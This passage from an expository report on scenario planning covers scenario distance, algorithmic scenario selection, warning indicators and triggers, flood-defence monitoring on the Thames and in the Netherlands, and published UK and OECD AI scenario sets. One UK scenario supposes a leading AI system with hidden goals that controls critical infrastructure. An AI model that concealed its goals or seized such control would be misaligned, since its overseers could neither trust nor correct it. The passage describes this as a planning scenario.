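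This calculation only works for a future that someone has already thought of. It also doesn't justify writing up every scenario, because the sisters could spend a year of weekends on futures that all call for the same break clause. They would do better to sketch many scenarios in a line or two each, test them roughly, and write full stories only for the few that expose different weaknesses. To choose those few, they need a way to tell whether scenarios are really different.

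### Measuring how different scenarios are

A simple measure of the distance between two scenarios is the number of factors on which they differ. If both have the street closed to cars and they differ only in whether the insurer stays or leaves, the distance is 1.

The sisters have five factors with two values each, so they can write each scenario as five digits. In the table, 0 means the factor stays as it is today and 1 means it changes.

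| Code | Insurer | Weekday footfall | Chain café | Street | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | Stays | High | Does not open | Open to cars | Kept |
| 11100 | Leaves | Low | Opens | Open to cars | Kept |
| 00111 | Stays | High | Opens | Closed to cars | Removed |
| 11011 | Leaves | Low | Does not open | Closed to cars | Removed |

Any two of these four scenarios differ on at least three of the five factors. The sisters cannot add a fifth scenario that meets this standard, whichever four they start with. Five scenarios form 10 pairs, so they would need at least 30 differences in total. Each factor can separate at most 6 of those pairs, which happens when two scenarios have one value and three have the other. The five factors can therefore produce at most 30 differences, so every pair would have to differ on exactly three factors. Any three scenarios would then have nine differences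 among them, which is impossible because each factor separates either none or two of their three pairs, making the total even.

Three scenarios built from two-valued factors cannot all differ from one another on exactly three factors. Each factor either has the same value in all three scenarios, and separates none of the pairs, or has a different value in one of them, and separates two pairs. The total number of differences across the three pairs is therefore even, but three differences per pair would make a total of nine.

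A fifth scenario will differ from one of the first four on at most two factors. Of the 28 combinations that the four scenarios leave out, 20 differ from one of the four on a single factor, and the other 8 differ from the closest of the four on two. A fifth scenario may still be useful, but it will be a variation on an existing one.

Requiring scenarios to be consistent can reduce the number further. The second scenario in the table failed the sisters' cross-impact check because it has a chain café opening on a quiet street after the insurer has left. If they exclude that combination, they can have at most three scenarios that all differ from one another on three or more factors. Once the insurer leaves, footfall must be low and no chain opens, so two such scenarios could differ only on the street and the parking, and the set can include only one of them. In the others, the insurer stays,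 which leaves four factors to vary, and at most two scenarios can differ on three or more of those four.

A weakness of the two-axis grid is that its four scenarios can be close together. Neighbouring corners are guaranteed to differ only on the axis that separates them, and the writers may fill in the remaining factors the same way each time.

The measure is limited because it treats every factor as equally important. In the earlier example of a government choosing an AI policy, "progress stalls" and "progress accelerates" differ on only one factor, but the best option changes from waiting to strict licensing. Two other scenarios could differ on four factors and leave the ranking of options unchanged. Planners should use distance to find candidate scenarios, then test whether each one affects the decision.

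### Letting an algorithm choose

With five factors, the sisters can look through every combination themselves. With ten factors of four values each, planners need a computer. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method starts from a consistency matrix, in which experts have rated each pair of values from −3 to +3. It then takes three steps.

1. The computer scores every combination by the average of its pairs and keeps the best, for example the top 10,000.
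2. It looks for the smallest set of combinations that together include every value of every factor.
3. If several sets are equally small, it chooses the one whose least consistent member has the highest score.

To cover every value of every factor, a set needs at least as many scenarios as there are values in the factor with the most. If one factor has four possible values, the set needs at least four scenarios, since each can include only one of them. The minimum number of scenarios therefore depends on how finely the planners have divided their factors.

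The last step can change which set is chosen. In an example about an electricity retailer, Seeve and Vilkkumaa compare two sets of four combinations. All four in the first set score 2.33. Those in the second score 2, 2, 2.67 and 3, for a higher average of 2.42. The method still picks the first set because its lowest score is higher. This seems right for a stress test, where a single unconvincing scenario gives critics an excuse to dismiss the exercise.

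Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization used the method in 2017 to plan for 2030. A project group of ten people drew on 20 expert interviews to select ten factors and gave each factor four possible values. The computer kept the 10,000 most consistent combinations. Four scenarios would have been enough to cover all 40 values, but the client wanted five, with some values that were not necessarily in the most consistent combinations. So the group chose the final set by hand, using a map on which similar combinations appeared close together.

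The map reduced many dimensions to two and showed only about 31% of the variation. The third and fifth scenarios looked closer on it than they were, so the group also had to compare their values in a table. Participants said they liked keeping all ten factors instead of choosing two at the start. Industries later used the five scenarios to prepare contingency plans and to find measures needed in all of them. This shows that the method can work within a tight schedule, but the project didn't compare the resulting plans with plans based on a different set of scenarios.

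Covering every value is a weak requirement when each factor has only two values. The sisters could meet it with two scenarios, one in which nothing changes and one in which everything does. This is the good-and-bad pair the handbooks warn about, and it leaves out every mixed future. Planners then also need a rule about distance.

Olaf Tietje in 2005 and Steven Lord and colleagues in 2016 developed distance-based methods, in which a computer searches the consistent combinations for a few that are as far apart as possible. Lord and colleagues designed theirs to allow for disagreement over what counts as different, and CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, used it in regional scenario projects on food security and environmental change. Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that these methods can omit a value even if participants considered it plausible and important. Because the two approaches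 have opposite weaknesses, a planner could have the computer search for the most widely spaced set among those that cover every value.

Neither approach checks whether the chosen scenarios matter to the decision. Henrik Carlsen, Robert Lempert and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by combining diversity with scenario discovery. The planner first finds the futures in which policies are vulnerable, then selects a small, varied set of them. This is closest to what a stress test needs, but it requires a model that calculates how each policy performs.

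### Fifteen scenarios that mostly concerned terrorism

A large set of scenarios can still cover a narrow range of events. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to help decide what police, fire and health services should be able to do. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined them in July 2005, twelve described terrorist attacks and the other three described an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

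The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the scenarios to list more than 1,600 tasks, about 300 of which it classed as critical. It then used these to derive 36 capabilities the country needed. State and local officials and experts in emergency planning questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and why so many involved terrorism.

DHS replied that the set was meant to cover the full range of response needs with as few credible scenarios as possible, not to predict events or rank risks. According to DHS, the set excluded events for which the country already had well-tested responses, and events that required only some of the capabilities needed for another scenario. It omitted floods, the most common natural disaster in the United States, and industrial and transport accidents. Officials also said they worried less about natural disasters because they had so much data and experience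 to draw on.

The rule about overlapping needs is a good one, because a scenario that calls for nothing new adds work without adding information. The distance between scenarios also depends on which factors planners count. The set is narrow by cause, since only 36 of the 105 possible pairs of scenarios pair an attack with a natural disaster. It is more varied by response, because a nuclear explosion, a contaminated food supply and a cyber attack call for very different skills. But four of the 15 scenarios were chemical attacks and four were biological, so the set may not follow the rule strictly.

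The mix of scenarios also affects any result that planners get by counting. Mengesha and colleagues point out that if planners weight every scenario equally, they implicitly give more weight to the types of event that appear most often in the set. A capability that helped in all 12 attacks and nowhere else would score 12 out of 15, while one that helped only in all three natural disasters would score 3. They argue that the emphasis on terrorism skewed the American list of capabilities, and that the scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

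The evidence of actual harm is mixed. GAO judged that the national plans were written for all kinds of hazard, and the set did include a major hurricane, so the failures after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 can't be blamed on a missing scenario. But Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that President Bush had told DHS in 2003 to prepare for all hazards, and that officials did not agree to shift their focus from preventing terrorism until 2005, after emergency services complained.

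For their AI scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing three two-valued factors in advance for each type of threat, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looking for a scenario in each of the eight combinations. This makes gaps easier to see but doesn't remove the bias, as they acknowledge, because another team would choose different factors. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they picked the most severe one, which skews the set towards severe outcomes.

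### Thousands of futures for the computer, a few for people

Some analysts think a handful of scenarios cannot be enough. In a 2003 RAND report, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed testing policies against very large numbers of computed futures, as robust decision making does. Once the model is built, each additional run takes almost no extra work, so the estimate of 160 hours for 32 scenarios no longer applies.

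These analysts don't expect anyone to read thousands of scenarios. In the American renewable energy study, scenario discovery reduced 882 runs to one short description. Similarly, the Finnish project used a computer to handle more than a million combinations and gave officials five stories.

The advice to use three to five scenarios is therefore best understood as advice about how many to show people. Planners need not stop at five when testing a plan if each test takes little time and effort. The sisters can try a thousand combinations in their spreadsheet in an afternoon, then discuss the three or four that would put them out of business.

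A spreadsheet is less help to a government deciding who should have the authority to shut down a data centre in an emergency. Nobody has a reliable model of how that would turn out, so people have to rate each scenario by hand, and the hours add up again. It makes sense to rate a small, varied set first, then spend any remaining time on the scenarios that differ most from those already rated.

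## Indicators that show which scenario is unfolding

Once the sisters have found the few futures that could put them out of business, they need to learn which one is unfolding while they can still act. Planners usually list indicators for this purpose, but many of these would appear in every scenario, and others would appear only after the planners had to decide.

### Threshold, trigger and early warning

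A threshold is the value at which a plan stops working, whether or not anyone notices. An early warning is a change that comes well before the turning point and is usually less certain. People often confuse these terms with "trigger", "indicator" and "turning point", but each refers to something different in the café example.

| Term | In the café |
|---|---|
| Turning point | The date of the insurer's break clause |
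| Indicator | The number of weekday lunches sold |
| Threshold | 70 lunches a day, below which the second shop loses money |
| Trigger | Under 80 lunches a day for eight weeks |
| Early warning | The insurer cancels its Friday sandwich order |

The gap between the trigger and the threshold gives the sisters time. If daily sales fall by two lunches each month, the drop from 80 to 70 takes five months. The sisters spend nearly two of those months confirming the fall, which leaves about three for talks with the landlord. If they had set the trigger at 70, they would start talking when the shop was already losing money.

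### Where planners find indicators

Planners can find indicators in the plan itself. In assumption-based planning, the RAND method, they identify assumptions that the plan depends on and that could prove false. Dewar calls these assumptions "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners then look for signposts that would show such an assumption starting to fail, and add shaping actions to help keep it true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. For the sisters' assumption about the office block, the letting agent's board is a signpost, a catering contract with the insurer would be a shaping action, and a break clause in their lease is a hedging action.

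An indicator found this way shows that the plan is in trouble, but not always why. Empty desks could mean that the insurer is about to leave or that its staff have a new rota.

In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed writing indicators into the policy, an approach known as adaptive policymaking. Officials attach a trigger to each indicator and agree beforehand on the response, which can range from a small correction to a complete review. This saves them from negotiating it during a crisis.

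Adaptation pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed for water management, start from the point where a policy stops working. Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and replacing the wall takes 25 years.

1. Planners find the condition under which the policy no longer meets its goal, here a rise of 40 centimetres. They call this an adaptation tipping point.
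2. They use scenarios to estimate when it will happen. The sea might reach that level in 2060 if it rises fast and in 2090 if it rises slowly.
3. They subtract the time needed to put the next policy in place. The town must decide by 2035 in the fast scenario and by 2065 in the slow one.
4. They look for indicators that would show before 2035 which scenario is more likely.

As in robust decision making, people only have to agree that the wall fails at 40 centimetres, without settling the probabilities first.

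*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) separates indicators of performance, such as flood damage, from indicators of outside conditions, such as sea level. Outside conditions tend to give an earlier and clearer signal because fewer other things affect them. Flood damage, for example, also depends on how many houses people build near the river. But officials may find damage figures more convincing because they measure what the policy is meant to prevent.

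Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which intelligence analysts list rival explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side. They then work across each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Randolph Pherson, another former CIA analyst, adapted the idea to test lists of indicators. The sisters could fill in a table like this one.

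| Sign | Insurer leaves | Chain café opens | Council closes street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agent's board on the office block | Very likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Weekday lunches fall below 80 | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Council surveys the parking spaces | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely |
| Ice-cream sales rise in a hot July | Likely | Likely | Likely |

If the sisters had started from the "insurer leaves" column and listed whatever fitted, they would have included falling lunch sales and might have felt sure they knew the cause. The row shows that a chain café would reduce lunch sales about as much.

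### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator should pass five tests.

- **It discriminates.** The sign is much more likely in one scenario than in another.
- **It arrives in time.** It comes far enough before the turning point for people to confirm it, decide and act.
- **It can be measured.** Two people who follow the same written procedure get the same reading.
- **It is hard to manipulate.** Nobody can cheaply change the reading without changing the thing it stands for.
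- **It has an owner.** A named person or body must respond when it reaches its trigger, and has the power to do so.

Published lists of criteria overlap with this one. Haasnoot and her co-authors ask for indicators that are measurable, timely, reliable and convincing, and that connect to the institutions that will use them. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two apply to the set of indicators as a whole, which should cover every important change with as few indicators as possible.

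Neither list includes resistance to manipulation. Both come from research on adapting to a changing environment, where measuring something like sea level does not affect it. Companies and governments can react to being watched, so planners who monitor them also need to check how easily an indicator can be manipulated.

### Whether a sign tells the scenarios apart

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change a probability. Suppose a government believes there is a 30% chance that AI will progress fast and a 70% chance that it will progress slowly. It considers two signs, whose frequencies are made up for this example. Companies start to trust AI systems with week-long projects in 80% of fast paths and 20% of slow ones. Spending on AI chips rises in 90% of fast paths and 80% of slow ones.

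chance of fast progress after the sign = (prior for fast × frequency in fast paths) ÷ (the same product for fast paths + the same product for slow paths)

For the week-long projects, the updated probability is (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. For chip spending, it is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or 33%.

| Sign | Chance of fast progress if it appears | If it doesn't appear |
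|---|---|---|
| Week-long projects | 63% | 10% |
| Rising chip spending | 33% | 18% |

Rising chip spending is more common in fast paths than the week-long projects are, but it barely changes the estimate because it is almost as common in slow paths. Someone who asked only "would we expect this if progress were fast?" would choose the wrong indicator. Chip spending is more useful when it doesn't rise, because that would happen in only 10% of fast paths.

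Two people who start with different probabilities can use the same sign. Suppose the sisters agree that a letting agent's board is four times as likely to appear if the insurer is going to leave than if it is going to stay. If the board goes up, the sister who began at 10% should move to 31%, and the one who began at 50% should move to 80%. They still disagree, but both now have a much stronger reason to ask for a break clause.

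Several signs together can provide stronger evidence if they are independent. In the government's example, a second independent sign with frequencies of 80% and 20% would raise the chance from 63% to 87%. If the second sign is a newspaper report of the first, the chance should stay at 63%. Haasnoot and her co-authors recommend tracking several indicators but correcting for the correlation between them.

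The frequencies are usually the weakest part of the calculation. There are no past AI transitions from which to count them, so 80% and 20% would be somebody's estimates. Planners can try other values to check whether a conclusion depends on these estimates. If the week-long projects appeared in 40% of slow paths instead of 20%, the result would fall from 63% to 46%, which might change what the government should do.

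### Whether it comes early enough

An indicator arrives in time if:

warning time ≥ time to confirm + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a sign appears 12 months before a turning point. Officials need 2 months to confirm it, and parliament then needs 18 months to pass a law. The law comes into force 20 months after the sign, 8 months too late. Even without the confirmation step, it would be 6 months late.

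If parliament had already given a regulator the necessary powers, the regulator might need 3 months to issue an order. Adding the 2 months for confirmation brings the total to 5 months, leaving 7 to spare. Whether an indicator is early enough therefore depends partly on the institution that uses it. A government can improve its warning system by passing a law in advance, even without finding a better indicator.

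Setting the trigger at a lower value also gains time, but more of the futures where no action is needed will usually reach that value. The next table continues the example with 100 imagined paths, 30 fast and 70 slow.

| Trigger | Warning time | Fast paths caught | False alarms | Chance of fast progress after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 months | 27 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 49% |
| Middle | 15 months | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 63% |
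| High | 6 months | 21 of 30 | 4 of 70 | 84% |

Only the low trigger leaves the 20 months that officials need to pass a law, but just over half of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do in response. An action is worth taking when:

chance of fast progress > cost if progress is slow ÷ (cost if progress is slow + net benefit if progress is fast)

Suppose a law that gives the regulator emergency powers costs £1 million to pass and would save a net £20 million in a fast path. The law is worth passing once the chance of fast progress exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. An order that stops companies from releasing new systems is more expensive. If it would cost £30 million in a slow path and save a net £20 million in a fast one, it is worth issuing only once the chance of fast progress exceeds 30 ÷ 50, or 60%.

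The government could therefore start on the law at the low trigger and consider the order at the middle one. Parliament would finish 20 months after the first alarm, 4 months before the turning point. If the middle trigger never came, the government would have spent £1 million on a law it did not use.

Haasnoot and her co-authors make a similar distinction with statistical tests. They suggest calling a trend strong if the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance is below 5%, moderate if it is 5% to 15%, and weak if it is 15% to 25%. A weak signal may be enough to start research or preparation. Planners usually want stronger evidence before building expensive infrastructure, but they may have to act on a weak signal if construction takes 20 or 30 years.

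Repeated false alarms also make people stop responding, an effect the calculation doesn't include. In spring 1973, Israel called up some of its reserves in response to signs of an Egyptian attack that did not come. Egypt continued to hold military exercises near the Suez Canal. When its forces gathered there again in October, Israeli intelligence judged that this was probably another exercise, and Egypt's attack took Israel by surprise.

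### Measurement, manipulation and ownership

Planners sometimes choose an indicator because they care about it, then find that it takes decades to show a trend. Extreme floods are rare, so a few more or fewer in ten years could easily be due to chance. Average river flow changes less erratically, and planners can use it instead if they have reason to believe that averages and extremes will change together. A good indicator also needs a precise definition, such as "average flow at this gauge during the summer half-year" rather than "river flow", so that everyone gets the same number.

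Egypt's exercises also show how an opponent can weaken an indicator. Troop movements near the canal had been a good sign of an attack, but Egypt repeated them without attacking until they were as likely in peacetime as before a war. Even without a secret plan, a company's staff have a reason to prepare for a test if its licence depends on the result. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

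The sisters might have this problem with the letting agent's board. If one landlord owns both the office block and the empty shop, he could wait until they had signed the lease on the shop before advertising the offices. They could reduce the risk by also watching signs he does not control, such as the insurer's job advertisements, because he would find it harder to fake three unrelated signs than to hold back one.

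The last test is whether someone is watching the indicator and someone with the power to act will respond. The sisters can give their cousin the job of counting lunches, but he cannot renegotiate the lease, so they might agree that he calls a meeting after the eighth bad week and that both sisters must attend within seven days. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017) adds that technical and political indicators need different people and different ways of learning. A hydrologist, for example, can judge whether a river is changing but has no special authority to say how much flooding the public should accept.

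### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are one of the best-known examples of a real plan guided by indicators. They include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river that closes to keep out dangerously high tides. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published a plan for the estuary to the end of the century. The plan has several pathways, and the agency can switch pathways or adjust the dates as conditions change. It checks ten groups of indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten years.

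The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports the readings from the first ten-year review.

| Indicator | Reading | What the agency did or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level at Southend | Rose by 1.4 mm a year over 1911–2018, but 3.6 mm a year over 1990–2018 | Used the highest official projection and tested others |
| Barrier closures | No statistically significant increase | Keep watching, and look for a better way to project closures |
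| River flows | 93% of the series rose over 30 years, possibly by chance | Collect more data |
| Condition of fixed defences | 97.5% met their target, down from 98.6% five years earlier | Give priority to repairing the rest |
| Homes in the plan area | 586,000, up 17% since 2009 | Review policies where change was greatest |

The barrier needs time for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average number of closures at or below 50 a year. But the yearly count is a poor early warning. The barrier closed more than five times in only eight of the years up to mid-2020, yet it closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014. A trigger set at 50 closures in a single year would have gone off in 2014 without showing that the long-term average had changed.

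The agency therefore relies on projections. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a computer model that simulates many possible years, with different tides, storm surges and forecasting errors. It also includes a natural tidal cycle that makes closures more frequent in some years. The model's results led the agency to bring forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

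The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the other changes. The agency moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It had favoured two options, but new estimates brought the costs and benefits of all the options closer together, so it kept them all open. It also raised the time allowed for planning the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15, which means deciding on them earlier even if sea levels rise as expected.

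These changes happened because the agency had to hold a review, even though no single indicator had reached a trigger. A regular review has an owner and a date, and it can cover new science that nobody thought to put on a list of indicators. But it can come too late if conditions change soon after the previous one.

Divided ownership of the defences weakens the plan. The agency maintains only 12% of the more than 3,000 fixed defences, which make up 39% of their total length. In much of London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected defence and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to make repairs, so it could detect a failing wall and still have to persuade the owner to fix it.

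In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take as long as 30 years to build. If it takes 30 years, the government would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and would have had to start by 2020 to finish by 2050. The official deadline of 2040 fits only the older assumption that the new arrangement must be working by 2070.

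### The Dutch signal group

The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and water shortages, also uses adaptation pathways. PBL's *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016) recommended creating a group to look for relevant changes outside the programme. The programme then set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water, and social and economic change.

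The group paired indicators that matter directly to policy with others that might show a change sooner. Haasnoot and her co-authors give these examples.

| Concern | Main indicator | Sign that may come earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Rising seas | Projected sea level on the Dutch coast | Measured global average sea level |
| Storm surges | How often the surge barriers close | How often a closure alarm sounds |
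| Changing rivers | Projected extreme flows in the Rhine and Meuse | Average flow in the summer half-year |

The programme recorded why it had chosen each indicator and who should collect the data. Some stakeholders had asked why they needed the system, since the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. Explaining the choices helped persuade them. The full lists were long, so the group separated what decision-makers need to know from what helps analysts explain it.

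To test whether the signs would come in time, researchers generated artificial weather records for a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100, then looked for the year in which a statistical test would detect a trend. In half of the records, a trend in the yearly shortage of rain compared with evaporation became detectable between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to detect. So even if the climate were already on the severe path, officials might wait decades for measurements alone to confirm it. That wait may be acceptable for enlarging a water channel but not for a project that takes 30 years.

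In its early work in 2017, the group warned of faster sea-level rise and heavier rainfall. When Haasnoot and her co-authors wrote in 2018, the sea-level signals had led to more research but had not changed the timing of any work. This was a reasonable response to an uncertain signal, because research costs much less than new dikes and could show whether the dikes were needed sooner.

However, the programme treated a detected trend as a signal and had not set specific values at which officials must act. This avoids false precision but leaves officials free to commission another study each time the evidence gets stronger. A deadline for the research to lead to a decision would limit that risk.

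### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

Water planners can use physical models to decide what to measure. For questions without such models, the Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method called conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, then asks which event in the next few years would change that estimate most. The expert estimates the probability of the event, then the probability of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. The interviewer can repeat the questions for each case, which produces a tree.

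A good question is about an event that would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. Suppose an expert puts an outcome at 10%. Event A has a 5% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 50%. If A doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 8%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. Event B has a 50% chance of happening and would move the estimate to 12% if it happens or 8% if it doesn't. On average, learning whether A happens moves the estimate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for B. The institute's measure of value is more technical, but it also gives higher scores to questions whose answers are expected to move the forecast.

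In a 2024 study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The interviews produced 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

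This suggests that experts can find better indicators when asked directly what would change their minds. But only eight people judged the questions, and they were predicting their own reactions. The study didn't measure whether they changed their forecasts when the answers came in, or whether doing so made them more accurate. The questions used for comparison were also fairly easy to beat, since people on forecasting websites may choose questions because they are entertaining or in the news.

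Another 2024 study by the institute suggests that a single indicator may do little to settle disagreement about AI risk. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their views most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about 1 percentage point. A good indicator will probably not end such an argument, so planners may do better to look for policies that both sides can accept.

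### Whether indicator lists improve judgement

Intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs for decades, but most of the careful experiments test the table of competing hypotheses rather than the lists. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked analysts to judge the probability of several hypotheses from the same evidence. Some had just been trained to use the table, and the others used no set method. The trained analysts were better at recognising which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

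In a 2019 study of 50 analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent.

These results suggest that filling in a table is not enough to produce a good probability. Heuer's method also concentrates on evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, while Bayes' rule uses evidence for and against it. Checking a sign against every scenario may still be useful, because the experiments gave analysts a fixed set of evidence and a short task, whereas a warning list is meant to help people notice change over months or years.

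A list of indicators for only one scenario can be worse than no list. In 1981 the Soviet leadership, afraid of a surprise nuclear attack, ordered its intelligence services to look for signs that the West was preparing one. Officers in London had to watch for lights left on late in government buildings and for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe because their superiors in Moscow had asked for them. Those superiors could then read the reports as confirmation. Lights also stay on late in peacetime. If the list had included how likely each sign was when no attack was planned, it would have shown that most of the signs were weak evidence.

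Mandel and his co-authors got better results than the table did by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts. The typical error fell by 61%. Planners could do the same with the frequencies in a Bayes calculation. The sisters, their cousin and a neighbour could each write down how likely a letting agent's board would be if the insurer were leaving and if it were staying, then average their answers before anyone sees a board go up.

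## AI scenario sets measured against the criteria

The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios, and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, has published one. Research groups have published several more. Planners who borrow one of these sets save months of work, but its gaps carry over into their plans.

### The British sets of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote its first scenario set in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. Officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Officials removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the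 five they thought most diverse and informative.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes five scenarios. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", very capable open models cause accidents and criminals misuse them. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a few companies' systems start to replace workers, and the public turns against them. In "AI 'Wild West'", there are so many moderately capable systems that the authorities cannot keep up. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a system too general for anyone to evaluate fully may have spread through the economy. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors hoped.

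The office deliberately left out any future that goes largely well. It wanted scenarios for policy testing, so it assumed the UK government would introduce no policies, and most of its experts thought the risks would need government action.

In June 2026 it replaced the whole set. For the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement. They had previously treated it as part of adoption, which mixed up how widely firms use AI with what happens to jobs. They rewrote all five scenarios:

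- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows, firms give AI little autonomy, and few people lose their jobs.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows, but open models nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Businesses benefit, and so do attackers.
- **Augmented Growth.** AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay in charge of most tasks and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy.** AI is equally capable, but firms use it to replace staff. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad.
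- **Take-Off.** AI outperforms experts at almost everything. The leading system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure.

The office added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. It again assigned no likelihoods and assumed no UK policy response. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
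|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 means the lowest outcome that officials considered plausible for 2030. Even AI that scores 1 for capability is substantially better than the systems of 2026.

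### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD. They describe what AI systems will be able to do, but not the effects on jobs, security and politics. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine technical experts and extrapolated past trends to develop four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

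Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each of nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. These scores stay the same if progress stalls, but if it accelerates they rise to 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots. Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than others. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but systems still can't retain what they learn from experience.

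Hobbs and colleagues also give markers for mid-2030. Each is a time horizon, meaning the length of task that AI completes about half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need to do the task.

| Type of task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
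| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Solving hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The software figures start from a horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months. In "Stalls" the horizon doubles only once more. In "Slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "Accelerates" each takes 10% less time.

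The days in this table appear to be 24 hours long. Eight doublings of 137 minutes make 35,072 minutes, which is 24 such days but 73 eight-hour working days, or more than three months of full-time work. The accompanying story for "Continues", however, describes tasks that take a person about a month. Comparing the marker with a test result in working hours therefore requires converting it first.

### Three sets that start from politics

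The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios that range from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off. Each has two endings, so readers get ten outcomes but have only five beginnings to learn. The point where a scenario splits is a natural place to look for a turning point. *AI 2027*, a detailed story from 2025, has one beginning and two endings.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures that differ in how centralised the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is and in whose power AGI increases. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

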